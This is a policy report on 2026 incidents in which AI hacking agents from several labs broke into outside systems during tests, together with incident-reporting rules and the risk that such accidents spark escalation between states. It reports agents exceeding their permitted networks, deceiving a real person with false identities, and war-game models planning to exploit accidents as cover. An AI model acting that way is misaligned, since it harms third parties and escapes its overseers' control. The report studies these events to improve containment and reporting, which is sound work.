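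The July account shows why a government's first warning should not try to explain the models' behavior. Anthropic's statements about what people did and intended held up. Nobody had told the models to attack those companies, and the tests were supposed to be offline. But its explanation of why the models went ahead was corrected in September, less than six weeks later. If Washington had passed that explanation to Beijing as fact, the correction would have looked like a retreat from a cover story.

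### What an outsider could check

Hugging Face could check OpenAI's account of the break-in against its own logs, but nobody outside Anthropic could do the same for most of Anthropic's cases. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript with light redactions and withheld the others to protect the victims. However, an agreement that initially ran for eight weeks gave METR wide access to transcripts and allowed Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it.

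The instructions given to the models would be the best proof of innocent intent, but they are also weaker evidence than one would hope. In Anthropic's four prompts, a suspicious reader would find an order to break into a target and a statement that there was no internet, but nothing about which systems the model was allowed to attack. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt did name the permitted networks, so AISI could use it to show that its agents had gone outside them.

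The hardest claim for outsiders to check is that there were no further cases. Anthropic's first search relied on AI agents and missed the January break-in. Staff found it in August only because they were assembling transcripts for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. That is reassuring, but the numbers come from the company, and the Nightingale researchers have shown that a developer's own announcements may be incomplete.

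### Engineering failure, misbehaviour, or both

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. There is good evidence for his claim about engineering failures. Anthropic believes that none of its four cases would have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended.

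But poor isolation explains how the agents reached their victims better than it explains what they did next. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The engineering flaw was the same for all three, so the difference must lie in the models. Anthropic is cautious about the lower figure, because the newer models caused harm only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. In the British case, no barrier failed, because the testers had allowed internet access on purpose. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the break-ins as a warning that highly capable models are difficult to contain. This fits the Hugging Face case best, because the agents there got through an existing barrier.

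Both readings rule out hostile intent but call for different fixes. On 13 October, 463 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter that draws on both. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, they called the failures "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". This is close to LeCun's diagnosis, though he did not sign the letter. The scientists want developers to keep hacking-capable models off outside networks by default. They also want an international body to set standards for safer access, and a requirement that organisations report containment failures to that body and eventually make them public.

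The case for such a registry does not depend on who is right about the cause, since aviation investigators record both pilot error and cracked metal. The AI Incident Database already lists the Australian break-in, but a volunteer register can list only incidents that someone has made public. The letter's proposed trigger for reporting, "containment failure", is more doubtful. AISI insists that its agents never escaped their sandbox, so that trigger might not cover the one case in which agents set out to deceive a real person. A duty to report unauthorised action against outsiders would cover both that case and the Australian one.

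### The published accounts against the checklist

The table compares the three fullest accounts with the main points of the checklist.

| Checklist point | OpenAI, on Hugging Face | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the evidence quickly | Locked down the main model's weights by 23 July, four days after the alert | Stopped its hacking tests the day it found signs of internet access | Isolated the machines within an hour |
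| Use independent investigators | METR and Redwood Research, on the models' behaviour | METR, on all four cases | Intended to use METR |
| Do not rely on the agent's own account | Compared evidence with Hugging Face | Relied on it in July, tested it by September | Reviewed all the runs; left open what the agents took to be real |
| Look for management causes | Staff let a test continue after an alert | A misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access | Did not revisit open internet access soon enough as models improved |
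| Publish basic facts within 30 days | One day after making the link | Six days after finding the first three cases | Seven days after the alert |

All three were faster than the checklist's standard. OpenAI was much slower in the Australian case, where 42 days passed between its internal record and the victim's public announcement. Anthropic also met the last point on the checklist by running newer models through a copy of the incident.

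The investigations were weakest on independence, because each organisation chose its own reviewer. All three chose METR, a small American group. Even if METR's work is excellent, a Chinese ministry that doubted an American company's account would be unlikely to accept an American reviewer chosen by that company. The accounts also give little detail about managers. OpenAI's report says that leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages to one another, but it leaves the company's handling of such warnings to a separate review.

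### Who heard before the public

The published accounts show only one foreign government, Australia, being told before the public was. Australia received the warning as the owner of the damaged system, 13 days before the prime minister's announcement.

In the British case, AISI briefed its own government's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it found the problem, according to Pinsent Masons. It told OpenAI on 3 August, a day before publication, and notified GitHub, the American platform on which the agents had created their false identities. In its July account, Anthropic wrote that it had notified Irregular, the three victims and the team that runs the Python library. It did not mention notifying any government. If one of the three victims was outside the United States, its government had to learn of the break-in from the victim or from the news.

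## How companies and governments report AI incidents to each other

Governments can warn each other only about incidents they know of. OpenAI knew of the break-in at Australia's health portal for about four weeks before it told the Australian agency. The US government could have warned Australia during that time only if OpenAI had told it first, and no federal law required the company to report the incident. How quickly one state can warn another therefore depends on domestic rules about which events a company must report, to which office and how soon.

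### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, defines three activities that people often confuse in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation at a May workshop of the American standards agency NIST. *Information sharing* is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. *Incident reporting* is formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. *Incident response* is containing the event and recovering from it.

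In the hospital case, the company would have been sharing information if it had told other developers, weeks earlier, that its agents had started using passwords they came across. It would be reporting the incident if it told its government the next morning that an agent had entered the hospital's network. The response began when the hospital's technicians cut off the agent's access.

A Frontier Model Forum issue brief gives two reasons to keep confidential information sharing separate from legally required incident reporting. Companies will share less if anything they say in a confidential forum can trigger a legal duty to report. And an authority that receives reports may still be unable to act on them, as Australia found with OpenAI's email.

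In the Forum's account, response happens during an incident and reporting happens afterward. That order suits a regulator, but a government that has to warn another state needs the report during the response.

### What other industries have learned

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine American fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a system by seven choices:

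- its goal, which is either to learn from failures or to hold somebody accountable;
- who submits reports and who receives them;
- whether it covers safety, security or rights incidents;
- how far a danger must have developed, from a mere hazard to actual harm;
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
- who gets to know the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does next, such as passing the information on, publishing it, ordering an audit or taking regulatory action.

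Whether a reporting system is meant for learning or accountability shapes most of its other design choices. Few systems manage both, because people don't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. American aviation therefore runs separate systems. Pilots and other staff can send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and the regulator, with some exceptions, cannot use the reports to punish anyone. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975.

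The same design failed on the railways, where only 23 of about 800 American companies joined a similar system run by NASA. Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's voluntary model would suit AI any better. Developers compete hard and have been reluctant to disclose details of their models and training data. Some of aviation's other voluntary programmes also depend on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

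Legal duties to report have worked better, at least for serious harm. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also stolen the key. Where states closed that loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%. The test of "materially" higher risk in California's AI law could allow similar evasion.

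No single party sees every incident. Even for collisions between aircraft and wildlife, which the American aviation regulator tracks closely, at least ten other sources supplement the main database. In the Hugging Face case, the victim and the developer each had half of the evidence. But adding reporting systems can make matters worse. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which duplicate each other. The US Coast Guard runs a simpler system, the National Response Center, a single contact point that takes reports of anything from pollution to railway accidents and forwards each one to the right agency. A similar contact point could help a company that has just found its agent inside a foreign server.

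The International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires a country to have a national reporting system before it can join the agency's international one. Governments could adopt the same condition for AI, since a government that receives no incident reports from its own developers has little to share.

### The duties in force

The European Union has the most detailed rules for AI developers. Article 73 of its AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents to the authority of the member state where they happen. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must also investigate the incident, and it must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

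Article 73 applies to little so far. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

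The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns that phrase into deadlines. Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds companies either way. After its first report, a signatory sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The signatory must analyse the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. But the Act's duties apply to general-purpose models on the EU market, so a developer could argue that they do not cover a purely internal model like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

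California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and explicitly includes internal models, but developers have to report only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved internal use. They do not have to explain the cause or notify the victim. The state may, but need not, forward the report to the federal government. If the victim is a hospital abroad, the warning would have to pass from the company to California, then to the federal government and then to the foreign government, and the law requires only the first of those steps.

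US federal law imposes no equivalent duty. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Congress has not legislated on what counts as an AI incident, how companies should report one or who should investigate. Axios adds that the state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face. The White House has drawn up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, but it contains no process for publicly reporting incidents that unreleased models cause. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish the framework. Companies saw the final version at a meeting in August but could not photograph it, so some are working from memory.

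Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bring frontier AI under federal oversight, and the final "R" in its name stands for "Reporting". Passing a law would not settle what companies have to report. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that Congress passed a reporting law for cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

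China regulated AI reporting early, but with a different emphasis. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report illegal content to the authorities and give users a way to complain. Broader rules on network security incidents, in force since November 2025, set much shorter deadlines and apply to anyone who runs a network. If a foreign AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital, the hospital would probably tell the Chinese government within hours. The government would be less certain to hear about a Chinese agent breaking into a foreign hospital, because the agent's developer could conclude that its own network had not had an incident.

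| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline for the first report | Information on causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (mostly postponed) | Provider of a high-risk system to the national authority | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | Provider must investigate; the first report may be incomplete |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatory with one of the most capable models to the AI Office | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Root-cause analysis |
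| California SB 53 | Frontier developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | None required |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developer to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | A short description of the event |
| China's network security rules | Network operator to the provincial cyberspace authority; critical infrastructure operators to their sector's regulator and the police | 4 hours for the more serious incidents; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Early analysis if available; a summary with causes within 30 days of handling the incident |

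Only the Chinese deadlines are short enough to help the ministers in the hospital case, and they apply to the operator of the damaged network. The developer, which knows what the agent was told to do, has at least a day to report under every other rule.

### A common form

Reports written for different authorities are hard to compare. In 2025, the OECD proposed a standard form in *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*. The form has 29 criteria in eight groups: basic facts such as the date and a description, the harm, the people and environment affected, the economic sector, the data, the model, the system's task and output, and anything else worth recording. Most criteria are optional. Countries can use the same form while keeping their own laws on who has to fill it in.

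The form would help two governments find out whether they had seen the same failure, for example if agents built on one model had entered hospital networks in both countries. It would help less on the first night of an incident, when a sender who knows only that its agent was inside the network between certain hours could complete just the basic facts and part of the section on harm. That would still be worth sending, provided the two sides had agreed to accept mostly blank forms.

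### What companies have promised voluntarily

The Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information in March 2025. It covers flaws in models (such as ways to bypass their safeguards), threats from people trying to steal or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum reports that the exchange led to concrete improvements in its first year, but gives no examples.

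The agreement would suit the hospital case poorly because it has no category for accidents as such, though a developer could share the discovery that its models are good at breaking into networks. In 2026, the members were still exploring how to share information with governments, and the Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting.

Companies that mostly supply or protect AI systems proposed a more ambitious scheme. On 4 August 2026, their coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance, published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors. The coalition has more than 120 member organisations, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

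SAFE's members would have to report any incident in which an AI system enters or exploits somebody else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it isn't authorized to. They would also have to report certain near misses. The duty would apply even if an incident had an innocent explanation. The draft specifically mentions systems that treated their surroundings as simulated, which was Anthropic's first explanation for its own cases.

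Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible data exposure, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where security and legal constraints allow, and give an update on repairs within 90 days. They would also preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, and its permissions and credentials. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compared the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder.

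Axios notes that SAFE has no safe harbour, meaning no legal protection for a company that discloses something damaging. A safe harbour is one of the main attractions of the NASA aviation system on which SAFE is modelled. The alliance is counting on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information about threats, but that habit may not carry over, because companies would be documenting their own wrongdoing rather than a hacking group's. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers", and the draft does not make them responsible for passing a warning abroad.

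On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new official term for AI). The accord is more about control than reporting. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies committed to controls that keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the process.

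The outside auditor could find incidents that a company had missed, as when Anthropic's preparations for METR uncovered its January break-in. But the findings could stay inside the company. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that the accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results. The commitments quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* do not include reporting incidents to the government either. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026).

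The Paris Call for AI safety and security (9 November 2026) comes closest to linking company reports with warnings between governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and four civil-society groups. The declaration was open to further endorsements, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI, one of the ten companies.

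The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" and say they are committed to early warning, but the detailed wording is weaker. They "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" between companies, between governments or between the two. They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text does not define a control incident, set a deadline or name an office to receive warnings.

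*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacked teeth. The most important potential participants, the United States, China, Google and Meta, had not signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared. Still, the Call addresses warnings between companies and warnings between governments in the same sentence, and its signatories could add the missing details without negotiating from scratch.

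### Should reporting be mandatory?

Companies have less reason to join a voluntary scheme when they have more to hide. This is a bigger problem in AI than on the railways because there are so few frontier developers that if one stayed out, a whole country's worst incidents could go unreported. The developers did disclose their 2026 break-ins, but they chose when to do so, and Google's admission came about four months after the events.

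The Frontier Model Forum warns that a broad duty to report could bury serious reports under trivial ones, and that tight deadlines produce unreliable accounts. The Forum is not neutral, because its members are the companies that would have to report, but it is right that the rules need to be precise. Vague rules are also easier for companies to evade. Wei and Heim recount that when American regulators asked carmakers for documents about safety defects, some denied that any defect existed, and one later recalled its cars over the problem it had denied.

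The complaint about deadlines is less persuasive. A first report need not include an explanation, and Wei and Heim suggest a phased duty to report severe incidents, with a quick notice first and the results of an investigation later. Anthropic revised its explanation of its own break-ins, which is a good reason to delay the analysis but not the notice.

A bigger problem for mandatory reporting is that laws tend to cover the wrong events. For example, most of the 2026 break-ins would probably fall outside California's definition. SAFE's draft would cover nearly all of them, but it has no legal force. The sensible approach is to combine a legal duty to report SAFE's central case (an AI system's unauthorised entry into somebody else's system) with a protected voluntary channel for reporting near misses.

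A duty of this kind could even strengthen voluntary reporting. Pilots value the protections they get for reporting to NASA because the aviation regulator could otherwise punish them. Leniency gives AI developers little reason to report incidents as long as they have little to fear from a regulator.

### Should reports be public?

Confidentiality is meant to encourage reporting, as is aviation's no-blame principle. In a survey of healthcare workers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Publishing details of a break-in can also help attackers exploit the flaw before anyone has fixed it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) therefore favours reports to trusted actors in government and industry. The American research organisation MITRE runs a scheme in which trusted contributors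 exchange protected incident data, and California exempts developers' reports from public records requests.

But secrecy limits who can learn from an incident. OpenAI's public disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to look for break-ins of its own. A private message to Anthropic might have had the same effect, but it would not have reached Google, the Australian government or the independent researchers who later found more traces of OpenAI's agents, unless someone had included them.

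The two aims conflict less if disclosure happens in stages. The victim needs to know at once, the authority can receive a confidential account within days, and the public can have the basic facts within a month. SAFE's draft follows roughly this order.

Rival governments have another reason to limit secrecy, because the Chinese government cannot tell whether an American company is reporting incidents privately to the US government or not reporting them at all. The US government could keep individual reports confidential but publish the reporting rules, so that other governments would know which incidents companies report to it and how soon. Even the companies that worked on the White House framework do not currently have a copy.

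## How an accident can lead to inadvertent escalation

If a government mistakes an AI accident for an attack and retaliates, the other side may retaliate too. Military strategists studied such sequences long before modern AI, and their terms help to show where a warning could stop the escalation.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 report by the American research organisation RAND, defines escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. Thresholds exist only in people's minds, so a state can cross one without noticing. In 1995, NATO planners fired cruise missiles at an air defence target in Bosnia simply because the missiles suited the job. NATO had not used them in that conflict before, and Serbian leaders saw their use as a major escalation.

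*Deliberate escalation* means knowingly crossing a threshold, usually to gain something. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to cripple the British war economy.

In *inadvertent escalation*, a state acts on purpose but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory. When UN forces pushed into North Korea in 1950, officials considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China had tried to warn them, but too subtly. It sent in its army, and the war went on for more than two years. Posen (1991) argued in *Inadvertent Escalation* that a conventional war could create pressure for nuclear escalation in the same way. NATO might attack Soviet radars and missile submarines only to win a conventional war in Europe, and Moscow might conclude that it was about to lose its ability to strike back.

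*Accidental escalation* starts with an event that nobody in authority intended. On 24 August 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

An AI accident can lead to more than one kind of escalation. In the hospital case, the agent's break-in is an accident. Suppose the hospital's government responds by disabling the rented servers that sent the commands. Its ministers regard this as measured self-defence, but the company's government doesn't know about the test, so it sees a foreign state sabotaging one of its companies for no reason. The ministers' response is inadvertent escalation because they acted on purpose but misjudged how the act would look to the other government. *Dangerous Thresholds* points out that a deliberate response to a false report of an attack also resembles accidental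 escalation.

Each kind of escalation needs a different remedy. Threats can deter a state from escalating deliberately, but leaders who do not know that a step is escalatory need information instead. Preventing accidents requires more reliable machines, better procedures and better-trained operators. The remedies can also conflict. Measures to deter an attack can make accidents more likely, and a government keen to exchange reassurances may look reluctant to fight.

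### From the accident to the crisis

The chain from an AI accident to a crisis has six links: the event, its detection, its attribution, a judgement about intent, time pressure, and the response. AI changes each of them, though not always for the worse.

An AI accident can be large from the start, because many copies of a model can make the same mistake at once. More than 1,200 agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in. One software fault could turn a whole *swarm* (a group of uncrewed craft that coordinate with one another) towards a foreign warship, and the ship's crew would reasonably assume that somebody had planned it. Owners could keep such events small by limiting how many copies can act at once and ensuring that one command stops them all.

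The victim may detect the event through software that makes mistakes of its own. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that developers would have to train a missile-warning algorithm on simulated data, since there is no large record of real nuclear attacks. An enemy might also hack or fool the algorithm. Staff watching the screen may miss the error because of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. In an experiment Horowitz describes, people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events the aid had not pointed out, and they followed its bad advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. A second, independent sensor would help, as would training staff on how the first one fails.

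The Hugging Face break-in showed that attribution can take days when the intruder is an AI agent. The quickest remedy is for the agent's owner to come forward. If the owner doesn't, the victim's government can ask the governments of the most likely owners about the intrusion before it accuses anyone.

AI raises the risk of inadvertent escalation mainly by making intent harder to judge. When a crewed ship strays across a border, the other side can see a broken rudder or hear the captain on the radio. With an AI system, outsiders cannot see how much autonomy it has, and Horowitz observes that it is hard to signal that an event involving software was an accident. A government already in a dispute with the owner's country will probably assume the incident was deliberate.

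Time pressure comes partly from the accident and partly from what leaders expect to happen next. If they think an AI-assisted enemy could defeat them within hours, they may put their forces on hair-trigger alert or let local commanders decide when to fire. Hurry also makes people rely on snap judgements. But faster software could also relieve the pressure, because a system that detects a real launch sooner gives leaders longer to think. In the hospital case, the technicians gave ministers the most time by disconnecting the network. This had serious drawbacks, but it stopped the agent, so the ministers no longer had to act before morning to protect that hospital.

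The last step is the response, which is also the step the victim controls most. Changing passwords, isolating networks and guarding other hospitals are easy to reverse and happen on the victim's own territory, whereas breaking into another country's servers is an act abroad that is not easy to reverse. If ministers feel they must do more, they can first tell the other government privately what they believe happened and what they are about to do, which gives it a chance to correct them.

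### What stopped the false alarm of 1983

In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly thought the alarm was false and reported a malfunction to his superiors. Oko did not use machine learning, but Horowitz calls the episode the most prominent public example of a machine error nearly triggering nuclear war. Nobody can know how close the episode came to causing a war, because Petrov's superiors would still have had to believe the alarm and order a launch.

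The chain broke at detection because a person willing to doubt the alarm stood between it and the people who could respond. Horowitz describes two ways AI could remove that protection. A military that trusted its algorithm completely might get rid of the watch officers. Or it might keep them, but automation bias might lead an officer in Petrov's position to accept the alarm as real.

An AI accident would be harder to stop at the same point. No missiles were flying in 1983, so better sensors could have shown that the alarm was false. In the hospital case, the damage is real, and more careful checks by the technicians would still show that an intruder closed the hospital. An officer in Petrov's position could doubt only the intruder's motive, and most of the evidence about that would be in another country.

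### How much a notice should change the victim's mind

A notice that says "this was an accident" is weaker evidence if attackers would often send the same message. An example with invented numbers shows how much weaker it can be.

Suppose the hospital's ministers think there is a 20% chance that the break-in was an accident and an 80% chance that it was an attack. Suppose the responsible government sends a notice after 80% of accidents, and attackers send a false one after 20% of attacks. Out of 100 such incidents, the 20 accidents produce 16 honest notices and the 80 attacks produce 16 false ones. Half of all notices are honest, so a notice should raise the ministers' belief in an accident from 20% to 50%.

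If attackers fake a notice only 2% of the time, the 80 attacks produce 1.6 false notices on average. Then 16 out of 17.6 notices are honest, and belief in an accident rises to about 91%. The general rule is

odds of an accident after a notice = odds before × P(notice after an accident) ÷ P(notice after an attack).

A notice multiplies the odds that the event was an accident by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 in the first case and by 0.8 ÷ 0.02 = 40 in the second. The table also includes a government that is already in a tense dispute and initially puts the probability of an accident at only 5%.

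| Belief in an accident beforehand | Share of attackers who fake a notice | Belief after a notice | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 20% | 2% | 91% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% | 17% | 1% |
| 5% | 2% | 68% | 1% |

A notice therefore helps more the harder it is to fake, and this matters most when relations are bad. A bare statement is easy to fake, but a notice that names the rented servers and promises to stop the agent at a stated minute is harder, because the victim can check both and an attacker would have to give up the attack. Even such a notice is not conclusive, since an attacker who wanted to close the hospital for only one night would lose little by stopping in the morning.

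A government's silence after an incident is also evidence that it was an attack. In the first case, 4 accidents and 64 attacks pass without a notice, so silence should lower the probability that ministers assign to an accident from 20% to about 6%. Silence is stronger evidence when the government reliably reports accidents. If it sent a notice after 95% of them, silence would lower the probability to about 1.5%. This is unfair to a government that is silent because the company has not told it about the accident. Ministers should therefore ask the other government directly, and give it time to question its companies, before they treat silence as a sign of guilt.

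Real ministers would not have these percentages, because there is no record of AI accidents between rivals from which to estimate how often attackers falsely claim that an attack was an accident.

### What war games and simulations have found

Because real cases are rare, researchers have used *war games*, in which people or AI models play the leaders of states in an invented crisis. The results are relevant both to how officials would behave and to what advice an AI model might give them if asked.

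*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, with language models simulating the same teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models broadly agreed but differed significantly in individual actions. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices. Models are therefore a poor substitute for real ministers, whose temperaments may determine whether they wait for an explanation.

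Exercises have also simulated crises that involve AI itself. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which players acted as the committee of senior officials that recommends an American response. Such exercises can reveal arguments that planners have missed, but four runs are far too few to show how often officials would misread an accident.

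In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models. In each simulation, copies of one model controlled eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, the nations chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even when the simulation began without a conflict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

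Those models are now old, and their behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had set them up. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. When they lowered its *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 1 to 0.01, the average escalation score fell by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. When they instead asked the model to think through ways of de-escalating before it acted, the score fell by 57% and the model took no nuclear actions. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. Their evidence for this is limited to one small model, ten runs per setting and a game that did not measure whether the nations achieved their other goals. Some escalation also remained in every version.

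*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the study closest to the subject of AI accidents. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action. Occasionally the program replaced the chosen action with a more escalatory one, to imitate a technical failure or an unauthorised act. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

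At least one such accident happened in 86% of the games, and the other side could not tell it from a deliberate move. Some models tried to take advantage of the confusion. Claude wrote that an accident its rival had mistaken for a real threat might give cover for deliberate nuclear posturing, and Gemini planned to exploit its new reputation for recklessness. An accident is most dangerous when the state that has it is already close to all-out nuclear war. The two worst outcomes for GPT-5.2 came from accidents of this kind. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in another, and the program changed both to all-out nuclear war.

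GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline. Its median peak was 900, compared with 175 in games without one, on Payne's scale, where 125 stands for nuclear signalling and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole increase. No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing. Payne did not compare games with and without a means of proving an accident, so the results do not show how much a credible notice would have helped.

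In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, but the share of answers that made nuclear threats ranged from 8% to 22% across models. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because some differences between states may make strategic sense, and their experiment could not show which ones do.

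Officials should worry more about how inconsistent the answers were. The models answered only 43% of the escalation questions the same way all five times. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A minister who asked only once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice.

GPT-5.2 was tested in both of the 2026 studies. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 64% of its games in Payne's study, but almost never chose nuclear use in the study by Jensen and colleagues. A game offers more opportunities to use nuclear weapons than a single question does, but this explains only part of the gap. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, and the turns were independent, it would use them in about 28% of 16-turn games. The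 rest of the gap must come from differences in design, such as having an opponent that fights back.

Neither study can show what a government would do after a real AI accident. The models faced no consequences for their choices, the results hold only for versions that developers have since replaced, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Their multiple-choice format also left out private messages and requests for more information, both of which the ministers in the hospital case would need. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The experiments are therefore more relevant to the use of AI for advice and analysis, such as the chatbot-assisted report that wrongly placed nuclear components on a Chinese ship.

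### Reasons for doubt

History gives some support to the view that the danger is exaggerated. *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. Germany's stray bombs on London and the Chinese intervention in Korea both intensified wars that had already begun. The American War of Independence started with a shot that neither commander had ordered, but *Dangerous Thresholds* says the shot did not cause the war. It also cites a series of accidents with American nuclear forces during the Cold War, none of which escalated.

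The need for ministers to authorise retaliation is less reassuring than it sounds, because they may authorise it after mistaking an accident for an attack. Two countries can also do each other great harm without going to war, for example through cyberattacks.

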